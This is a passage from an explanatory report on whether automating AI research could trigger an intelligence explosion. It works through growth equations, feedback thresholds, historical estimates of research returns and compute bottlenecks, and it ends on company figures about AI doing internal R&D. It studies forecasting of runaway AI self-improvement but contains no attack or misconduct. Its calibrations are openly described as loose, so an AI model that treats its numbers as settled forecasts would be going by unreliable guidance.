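No real system could follow the last column to its end. The fiftieth doubling would take about five hours, and later ones would take minutes, then seconds. This is possible in the equation because each gain speeds up research as soon as it is discovered. In practice, a company first has to build the improvement into a new system and test it. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If each generation takes at least a month, at most 46 fit into 46 months, and 46 finite gains can't produce an infinite one. Growth can reach infinity on a definite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can't shorten the generation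 time any further.

Efficiency probably has an upper limit as well, since training a capable model must take some computation. Like Solomonoff, Ord takes an infinite result to mean that the model stops being valid before that point, and he is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity.

### The three-factor condition

Making R proportional to A leaves out an intermediate step. Better algorithms make the AI more capable, and a more capable AI then contributes more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues give each step its own elasticity. Let c be the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in efficiency, and e the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in capability.

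A one per cent rise in A now affects the speed of discovery in two ways. It changes it by 1 − β per cent directly, as in Jones's equation, and by λ · e · c per cent through better AI. Growth accelerates if the total is above one:

(1 − β) + λ · e · c > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

(λ / β) · e · c > 1

Progress accelerates without more people or chips only if the return to research, multiplied by the elasticity of effort to capability (e) and the elasticity of capability to efficiency (c), exceeds one. If the return is 1.5, e is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the product is 0.6 and progress fades. With the same return and c, e would have to exceed 1.33 for progress to accelerate.

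The condition partly avoids the problem that capability has no natural unit. If researchers squared every capability score, c would double and e would halve, but their product would stay the same. Researchers still need to use the same capability scale to measure both c and e.

According to a METR note by two of the paper's authors, the most uncertain relationship is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating the main part of this effect, e, from spending. If a company divides its research budget as efficiently as possible, increasing an input by one per cent raises research effort by one per cent multiplied by that input's share of the budget. Suppose AI systems that do research take 10 per cent of the budget, and making them one per cent more capable is worth as much as running one per cent more of them. Then e is only 0.1, because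 the other 90 per cent of the budget goes to people and trial runs that have not improved.

This makes e unlikely to be constant. It could rise as AI takes over more kinds of work and companies move money towards it, or fall if the shortage of trial runs gets worse. The paper's rough calibration puts today's loop below the threshold, but the paper says e is probably increasing.

### Speed, amplification and delay

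*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, reaches nearly the same threshold by a different route. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, x, which rises by a fixed amount whenever the cost of a fixed set of research tasks falls by a fixed percentage. He then defines

reproduction number = χ · a / σ

The gain a is how strongly a rise in x would increase research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that gain that survives testing and training and reaches the next system. The hardening σ is the rate at which research loses productivity as x rises. When the three combine to a value above one, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one later, much as an infection spreads when each patient infects more than one other person. When the value is below one,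 the improvement's effects die away.

If x is the logarithm of A, this is the three-factor condition in other symbols, with β as σ and λ · e · c as χ · a. Burtsev adds the separate share χ. In METR's NanoGPT test, the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 per cent of the speed-up from Claude Opus 4.8. This is a rough example of χ on one small task. The papers that reviewers rejected in the shadow evaluations would have had a χ near zero, although agents did almost all the work. A team in which people check and merge AI's suggestions quickly could have a much higher χ.

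The reproduction number does not depend on how fast research is going. If a company doubles its staff and chips, improvements arrive twice as fast, but the easy ones also run out twice as fast. Suppose a rich company has a reproduction number of 0.6. An extra gain of one point leads to another 0.6 points, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 including the first point. In a poorer company with a number of 1.1, the same gain leads to 1.1 points, then 1.21, and reaches 2.6 points in the tenth round. The rich company could lead on every benchmark for years even though only the poorer one had a self-amplifying loop, so a steep benchmark curve is weak evidence about whether a company has such a loop.

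Delay limits how fast amplification can go. However quickly a company does research, the growth rate of an extra gain cannot exceed

ln(reproduction number) / delay

With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, an extra gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every half-year, or 2.25-fold a year. If research currently gets twice as hard each year, Burtsev's equation gives growth of about 1.26-fold a year. Doubling the pace of research raises this to 1.43-fold, and doubling it again raises it to 1.63-fold. Halving the delay would raise the maximum to about 5.1-fold a year. This agrees with Ord's argument about generation time, although Burtsev's result concerns small disturbances to an existing course of progress and Ord's concerns growth to infinity.

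### How a limit ends the run

A loop that starts to amplify does not have to keep amplifying. In Burtsev's model each research paradigm has a limit X, and hardening increases as capability approaches it. In slightly changed notation,

σ = h / (X − x)

where h is a constant. Halfway to the limit, research hardens twice as fast as at the start, and nine tenths of the way there it hardens ten times as fast. Unless the gain also grows without bound, the reproduction number falls below one before x reaches X.

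Burtsev simulated this with X set to 1, human-level general AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He chose the basic pace so that human-level AI would take 24 years without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys. The share χ starts at one half and rises with capability, and the delay is six months. The peak values in the table follow from his formula.

| Gain a | Peak reproduction number | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
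|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Burtsev picked these values to produce different kinds of behaviour. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ, so the results are not forecasts. They do show that feedback can matter a great deal without amplifying itself. In the second row, superintelligence arrives about 22 years sooner even though the reproduction number never gets near one. In the third row, the number starts at 0.75 and is above one only while x rises from about 0.11 to 0.30. It is well below one again by the time AI reaches human level, but the progress made while it was above one is permanent.

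A new architecture or training method could move the limit outwards. That would lower σ and raise the reproduction number at once, so a technology might go through several bursts with slower periods between them.

### Several loops at once

So far a single quantity, A or x, has fed back on itself. But the gains that make training cheaper are not always the ones that make AI cheaper to run, and cheaper running is what allows a company to employ more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two in an appendix. In a made-up example, suppose that the effects on the speed of research are these:

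| Effect of a one per cent rise in: | Training efficiency | Running efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of improvement in training efficiency | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Speed of improvement in running efficiency | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Neither kind of efficiency could sustain acceleration on its own, because 0.7 and 0.6 are both below one. But the two accelerate together, because when both rise by one per cent, research on training efficiency speeds up by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 per cent and research on running efficiency by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per cent.

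The number 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the table. Any such table of positive effects has one mix of gains for which each kind of research speeds up in proportion to its own gain, and the eigenvalue is the factor of proportion. Here the mix is equal parts. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that in an economy where discoveries in each sector help research in the others, growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue exceeds one.

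Whether progress fades can depend on the links between loops. If the 0.4 in the table fell to 0.2, the eigenvalue would drop to 0.97 and progress would fade. Cunningham and colleagues think this link is currently weak, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT test gained little from spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run. Making the agents cheaper to run would therefore help them about as little.

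Revenue adds more loops. It buys training compute and data, which improve the AI directly, and it buys trial runs and AI researchers, which improve its algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that these inputs accumulate in proportion to revenue, and show that the loops' contributions can then be summed. If the loop through algorithms contributed 0.60, purchases of training compute and data 0.25, and purchases of research compute 0.20, the total would be 1.05. The company's progress would accelerate, even though its research department's progress would not if its resources were fixed.

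Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, in which full automation of software research, with only 5 per cent automation in other sectors, led to infinite growth within six years. They also found that bottlenecks do not change the result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, because agents in the shadow evaluations were weakest at the parts of research that are hardest to score.

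Slower loops may be more likely to sustain themselves. In *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the chance that each loop would be enough by itself to keep progress accelerating at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production, which has to wait for new factories. These figures are judgements, not estimates from a fitted model.

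The same mathematics applies to a group of laboratories. Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6, and each gains another 0.25 from the published work and tools of each of the other two. An improvement that all three share has a reproduction number of 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1. Burtsev concludes that an industry can be self-amplifying even if none of its members is. A law fitted to one laboratory's internal data would not include this effect.

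### Is one number enough?

All these equations reduce the quality of AI to very few numbers. In the simplest one, a thousand copies of a weak researcher are worth as much as one researcher who is a thousand times as productive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's own model separates capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, which is how much AI gets done per unit of compute on those tasks.

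The distinction matters most before AI can do all the work. By Amdahl's law, if people still have to do a fifth of it, research can speed up at most fivefold, no matter how many copies of the AI are running. Removing that limit requires AI capable enough to do the remaining fifth.

Ord sees an error in the opposite direction. When A measures only efficiency, he writes, the equation describes a "labour explosion", a growing number of equally intelligent workers. Since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, he regards the result as something of a lower bound. Both views can be right, because the model Ord describes begins with AI that already does research as well as people. The simple equation probably overstates the loop's effect before that point and may understate it afterwards.

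The equations also rely on the assumption that Gundlach and colleagues found evidence against, that a better algorithm is worth the same at every scale of training. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative, in which T is training compute and

capability = min(A, T) · T

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. A software loop would then stall until more chips arrived, no matter how good its algorithms became. However, companies kept paying for larger runs, and that may be the only reason researchers found algorithms that suit large runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that suit smaller runs, as university laboratories already do.

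### Do the exponents stay the same?

Past values of λ and β come from research staffs that grew two- or threefold a year. An AI workforce could grow a thousandfold in much less time, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* warns that research may not divide easily among that many workers. If λ stays at 0.8, a thousand times the effort makes discovery about 250 times as fast. If λ falls to 0.3 because most experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, discovery becomes only 8 times as fast.

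Even the shape of the equation is a choice. Economists usually raise A to a constant power, and in that family growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this is a feature of power laws and not of feedback in general. If the speed of progress is some function f(A), each small gain dA takes dA / f(A) of time, so the whole climb takes

∫ dA / f(A), from the starting value to infinity

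If this integral is finite, A reaches infinity in finite time. The integral is infinite for f(A) = A · ln A, even though A then grows faster than any exponential. The elasticity of f is 1 + 1/ln A, which falls from 1.43 when A is 10 to 1.07 when A is a million. It is always above one, so progress keeps accelerating, but it falls toward one quickly enough that A stays finite at every date.

The difference matters less in practice than it may seem. Suppose A starts at 2 in the units of that formula and the first doubling takes 6 months. The next three take 3.5, 2.5 and 1.9 months, and after five years A has doubled 1,023 times. Finite growth that large is no more believable than infinite growth, so both curves are useful only for the early part of a run.

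Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a curve by treating their condition as local. A company can use it to check whether progress is accelerating at the current elasticities. To forecast how long the acceleration will last, the company would also need to know how the elasticities change.

### Can hyperbolic growth last?

Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, citing a 2024 critique by the philosopher David Thorstad. They add that frictions in natural systems usually slow growth long before it nears infinity, which produces an S-shaped curve. As the table of doublings shows, a millionfold gain requires twenty doublings in a row, and the return to effort has to stay ahead of the growing difficulty throughout. Finding that λ exceeded β during the first two or three doublings would be slim evidence that it would keep doing so for the rest.

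Ord replies that a model can be useful without holding forever. Exponential growth describes the early part of many processes that later level off, and a hyperbola could do the same. If the plateau lies many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the hyperbola might fit only briefly but over an enormous range of capability. He cites Michael Kremer's 1993 study of the last million years, which found that the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. This hyperbolic growth ended in the twentieth century, when population growth began to slow.

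The METR note replies more directly. It lists several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, compute and experiments, but doesn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them, so it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is a fair answer to anyone who calls an explosion impossible, but it gives no positive reason to expect one.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to the height of the ceiling. Adding one to the accelerating example gives

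dA/dt = A^1.2 · (1 − A / A_max)

The growth rate now rises until A reaches a sixth of A_max, then falls. Growth peaks at about 2.3 times its original rate if A_max is a thousand times the starting efficiency, and at about 9 times if A_max is a million times the starting efficiency. Neither Jones's equation nor the three-factor condition contains A_max, so it must be estimated from other evidence.

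## What do past records say about the exponents?

Nobody can observe the ceiling yet, but records of past research offer some evidence about the exponents λ and β. Most estimates give only their ratio, λ / β, which is the return to research. A fully automated loop on a fixed stock of chips accelerates if this return is above one and slows if it is below one.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

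The simplest estimate, from the last section, divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method and recommends it only for rough figures. It is exact only when both grow at steady rates, because efficiency takes time to respond when the growth rate of effort changes.

Suppose a field's true return is 1, with λ and β both equal to 1, and its research effort starts to triple every year. At first, its few researchers can add little efficiency compared with what the field already has.

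| Year | Research effort | Efficiency | Growth in efficiency that year | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2-fold | 0.17 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.6 | 2.0-fold | 0.63 |
| 4 | 81 | 9.0 | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| 5 | 243 | 25.2 | 2.8-fold | 0.94 |

A forecaster who measured only the first year would estimate the return at 0.17 and expect any self-improvement loop to fade quickly. The estimate can also be too high. If the field then held its effort constant, efficiency would still keep rising, so the estimated return would be infinite.

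With enough yearly data, a statistical fit can in principle estimate λ and β separately and avoid this problem. But this requires research effort and productivity to move differently, and they rarely do. In the best-known data on the American economy, their correlation is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data help separate the exponents only about as much as three years would if the two series were uncorrelated.

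### Estimates from the economy and from software

Those data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity, meaning output that growth in labour and capital does not explain, rose by 1.41 per cent a year, while research effort rose by 5.15 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own method gives about 0.32. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the data, they got 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06 assuming that more research helps at all. At a return of 0.27, research effort must grow thirteenfold to double productivity.

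Erdil and colleagues found only weak support for the assumption that research raises productivity. They could not rule out, at the usual standard of significance, that measured research effort had no effect (p = 0.13). Bloom and colleagues had measured that effort as spending on intellectual property divided by the earnings of college-educated men, which may be a poor guide to the research that matters. There are other good reasons to believe that research raises productivity, but the figure of 0.3 deserves less confidence than its frequent use suggests.

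Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work's finding that research gets harder in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The return can still be high. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, research gets harder with every advance, but the return is five.

Software is a closer comparison with AI. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program that needed less and less computing between 2013 and 2024 to play at a given strength. Their estimate depends heavily on 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks and efficiency jumped. It is also unclear whether to count the effort of only the people who work on the leading chess programs or of everyone who writes game-playing programs. The narrower group usually grows faster while a field is young, so counting only that group gives a lower estimated return.

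Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, read these software estimates as imperfect and mixed evidence that leaves a return above one possible. Eth and Davidson are more confident, arguing from past data in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback from automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought's 50 per cent chance that software alone would keep progress accelerating therefore amounts to roughly even odds that the return is above one. A forecast also depends on other factors. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, separate the return from the initial speed-up that automation brings, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns to researchers who work in parallel.

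### Why the estimate for AI comes out at one

For AI itself, Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year, and research effort too. A quantity that triples yearly has a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1, so

return to research = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

A return of one is exactly on the threshold for a fully automated loop. In the three-factor condition, the result then depends on the other two elasticities. Two researchers who co-wrote the paper describe the whole calibration in a METR note as very loose and a first draft.

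Small errors in the measured growth of efficiency greatly change the projected pace of progress. If efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the return would be 1.14, and at 2.5-fold it would be 0.83. In the equation for a fully automated loop, with β at 1 and a first doubling that takes six months, the tenth doubling takes two and a half months if the return is 1.14 and 17 months if it is 0.83. No existing measurement of algorithmic progress is precise enough to distinguish 2.5-fold from 3.5-fold growth.

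Effort is no easier to measure. It combines staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. Each should count in proportion to its share of spending, but those shares are mostly secret. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that share, if staff doubled each year, which is the low end of the estimates, and chips grew 3.3-fold, effort grew 2.8-fold and the return is 1.07. Measuring total spending and correcting for prices would avoid the need for shares, but no existing price index suits a business in which chip prices fall rapidly while wages do not.

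Defining effort differently changes the estimated return much more. Frontier companies build on ideas from universities and from one another, so one could count the effort of the whole field. If that effort had grown only 1.5-fold a year, a threefold annual gain in efficiency would imply a return of 2.7.

The steady path may also have ended. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI that writes code internally had grown 100-fold in six months. They therefore use the older growth rates, which match the period of their efficiency estimate. For example, suppose AI researchers account for 5 per cent of research spending and multiply 100-fold in a year while everything else triples. Effort then grows 3.6-fold. If efficiency has not yet responded and still triples, the estimated return drops to 0.86, even though the difficulty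 of research has not changed.

### How fast have algorithms improved?

Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually infer it from the progress that extra training compute does not explain. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The paper analysed hundreds of past language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year and about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

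Companies tend to adopt better algorithms and larger budgets together, so a fit of this kind can easily attribute gains from one to the other. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an argument that correcting for this might cut the 22,000 figure by a factor of about ten. Their own experiment-based reconstruction gives a gain of 2.1-fold a year along the compute trend of notable models. That trend rises less steeply than the compute trend of the best model at each date.

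Other estimates are higher. Genewein and colleagues cite one of about sixfold a year, based on combined scores from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues cite two that cover the whole process of making a model, including the training after pretraining. A 2025 paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker gives 3.5-fold, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives tenfold.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Return if effort triples yearly |
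|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, notable models | 2.1-fold | 0.68 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Whole process | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| Benchmark estimate cited by Genewein and colleagues | Modern models, many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1.63 |
| Epoch AI | Whole process | 10-fold | 2.10 |

If β is again 1, each doubling of efficiency would take 25 per cent longer than the one before at the lowest of these returns, and less than half as long at the highest.

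The uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because the rows do not measure the same thing over the same years. An estimate for the whole process also includes gains from better data, so its measure of effort should include spending on data. If that measure grew more than threefold a year, the return would be below 2.1. But for the earliest years in the table, nobody has shown that effort tripled each year.

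### Gains that depend on scale

To find where the 22,000-fold gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues put older versions of parts back into a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Together, the tested changes made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that language models used before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token raises the total to about 76, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

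The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to measure how quickly the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Extrapolated to the compute typical of a notable model in 2023, their results imply a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and amount of training text contributes another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and the remaining changes contribute 2.6. The product is about 3,360, within a factor of 6.5 of the historical estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and Chinchilla's rebalancing account for 88 per cent of it.

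If an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, measured efficiency can rise for years after researchers stop improving the algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers of one modern design, each trained on a larger budget than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but is always twice that of an ordinary transformer, which gives a growth rate of zero. Both rates are correct, but dividing the first by the growth of research effort credits researchers with gains that came from buying chips.

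The formula from the last section, capability = min(A, T) · T, shows how large this error can be. Suppose researchers already have an algorithm with A = 1,000 and nobody improves it, while training compute T quadruples each year for a while and then stops growing. A forecaster who does not know this calculates efficiency in the usual way, by dividing capability by compute.

| Year | Training compute (T) | Capability | Apparent efficiency |
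|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 256 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 4 | 64 | 4,096 | 64 |

After three years, the forecaster believes that efficiency quadruples every year. If research effort tripled each year, the estimated return is 1.26, which would suggest that a company that automated its research could expect progress to accelerate on its existing chips. But capability actually stays at 4,096 from the third year on.

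This example is deliberately extreme for clarity. Gundlach and colleagues make the milder claim that algorithmic progress may slow substantially if energy, chip supply or regulation limits the growth of compute. They add that such limits would make new algorithms harder to find, since a method that outperforms the old one in large runs might do worse in a small trial.

The finding relies on a very long extrapolation, from models with at most 29 million parameters to a typical 2023 training budget, and people have worked far less on tuning LSTMs at scale than on tuning transformers. But when the researchers varied the gap between the two trends by 25 per cent in either direction, the same two discoveries still accounted for most of the gain. They did not run experiments on data, and their study ends in 2023, before reasoning models.

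*Algorithmic progress in language models* also tested whether better algorithms had changed how steeply performance improves with scale, and concluded that the effect was negligible. But it used historical models, whose algorithms and budgets improved together, while Gundlach and colleagues varied the two separately. Earlier work on speech models likewise found that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly certain, but the factor of 352 seems much less certain.

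### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

Better algorithms may need larger final training runs, and finding them may take more trial runs. The return to research is calculated with effort as a single quantity, so it cannot show what happens when AI greatly increases the number of researchers but the chips for experiments stay the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does not model this case, although it acknowledges that experimental compute could hold research back.

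Whitfill and Wu address it with a standard formula from economics. With K for research compute and L for researchers, human or artificial,

effort = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ reflects how much compute matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. The table shows how much research effort a company gets from adding researchers when compute stays fixed at 1 and γ is one half.

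| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is below one, research effort can't rise above a ceiling, here twice its starting value, no matter how many AI researchers the company runs. An explosion on fixed chips would then require research to get easier with each advance. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion. When σ is above one, an explosion requires the usual condition, that the return to research exceeds one. When σ is exactly one, compute keeps a fixed share of the contribution to research effort, and an explosion requires the return multiplied by 1 − γ to exceed one.

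To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. If researchers and compute can easily replace each other, a company should shift strongly towards whichever has become cheaper. The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The first estimate of σ was 2.58, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in salaries relative to the price of computing went with about 2.6 per cent more compute per researcher. A value that high would make a compute bottleneck unlikely.

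The second version assumes that research depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Computing got cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that the price of each such experiment rose faster than salaries. Companies bought the compute anyway, which suggests that they could not do without it. In this version, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

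It is hard to choose between the two versions. The first rests on better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. Whitfill and Wu do not choose, and Cunningham and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

The data also have a serious gap, because companies do not publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. Epoch AI, however, estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed, both results could be distorted. The second result is more vulnerable, because using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed.

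The first result is also less robust than it looks. σ stayed well above one in most checks, but it fell to 0.89 when compute prices were calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe that as qualitatively similar, but in their model a value below one puts a ceiling on research effort.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that limited compute need not be a bottleneck. In the past, better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could support more and more of them. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve the final run just as much. Suppose a company uses 90 units of compute a year on experiments and 10 on its final run, so it can run nine trials as large as the final run. If efficiency triples the next year, its experimental compute is enough to repeat the previous year's final run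 27 times. But the new final run still uses 10 units and achieves more with them, so the company can still run only nine trials of that size.

Both arguments can be correct, in which case the disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from trials smaller than the full run. If the most valuable algorithms stand out only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, small trials will miss many of them. But AI might get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. If researchers could learn from one small trial what now takes ten, the company would in effect have ten times the experimental compute without buying more chips. The two estimates of σ cannot settle this, because both rest on the assumption that skill at predicting from small trials stays constant.

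*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill (2025) for Epoch AI, states its conclusion in its title. A direct test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and compute, then compare their progress. Further analysis of past spending is a weak substitute because none of the 27 observations is close to the disputed case, in which a research staff grows a thousandfold while using the same chips.

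## What do measurements inside AI companies show?

A randomised trial of staff and compute would be the best evidence, but companies have mostly published simpler figures about their own work. The three-factor condition depends on e, the percentage rise in research effort when AI becomes one per cent more capable. None of the published figures measures e directly. They measure how much of the work AI does, how often it succeeds, or how much faster people think they work with it.

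### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the preview release of Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because line counts measure quantity rather than quality.

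These two figures do not measure how much human work Claude replaced. If people had typed the other 20 per cent themselves, they would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024 (0.2 × 8), which is hard to believe when one employee reports having written no code for about five months. Some of the remainder is auto-generated, and some is Claude's work that was not recorded as such. Claude also does jobs that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 it shipped over 800 fixes for one class of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Because the company would otherwise have left that job undone, the fixes did not speed up research by four years.

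Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers model-development work beyond coding. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each one was on a scale from Epoch AI.

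The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

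That is a large change in six months, but part of its steepness may come from how the index counts tasks. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised a quarter of them to AL4 at once. The index could then flatten while Claude kept improving, once the remaining tasks were all far short of AL4. The index also relies on Claude to grade Claude's work.

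Even if it were graded perfectly, the share of tasks that Claude leads would be a poor guide to speed. If every task took the same time, Claude removed all the human work from the 26 per cent it leads, and nothing else changed, the same staff could do 1.35 times as much. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also saves time on tasks it does not lead, or lower, because supervision takes time.

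### What agents can finish without help

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's data show that this direction is substantial. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The published figure does not distinguish a one-line correction from an hour of rescue work.

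OpenAI also found that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time humans worked. The median researcher, ranked by use, spent more than $600 a day on agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. These figures measure what goes into research, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to them as one that finds a better training method. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so agents may explain only part of the increase. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text agents produced.

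Anthropic's figures on judgement are the most relevant to the weaknesses that the shadow evaluations found. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate, as judged by another Claude model, reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also looked at 129 moments in research sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It gave Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude judge that knew how the session had ended preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64 per cent.

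Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers choose badly at one moment in ten, these rates imply that the model would have the better idea about 24 per cent of the time overall. Every model faced the same moments, so the rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still evidence of progress, but it does not show that Claude should take over the decisions.

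The agents look much stronger when people supply the goal and the score. In another Anthropic project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, a difficulty that small-scale searches for architectures also face.

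### How much more people get done

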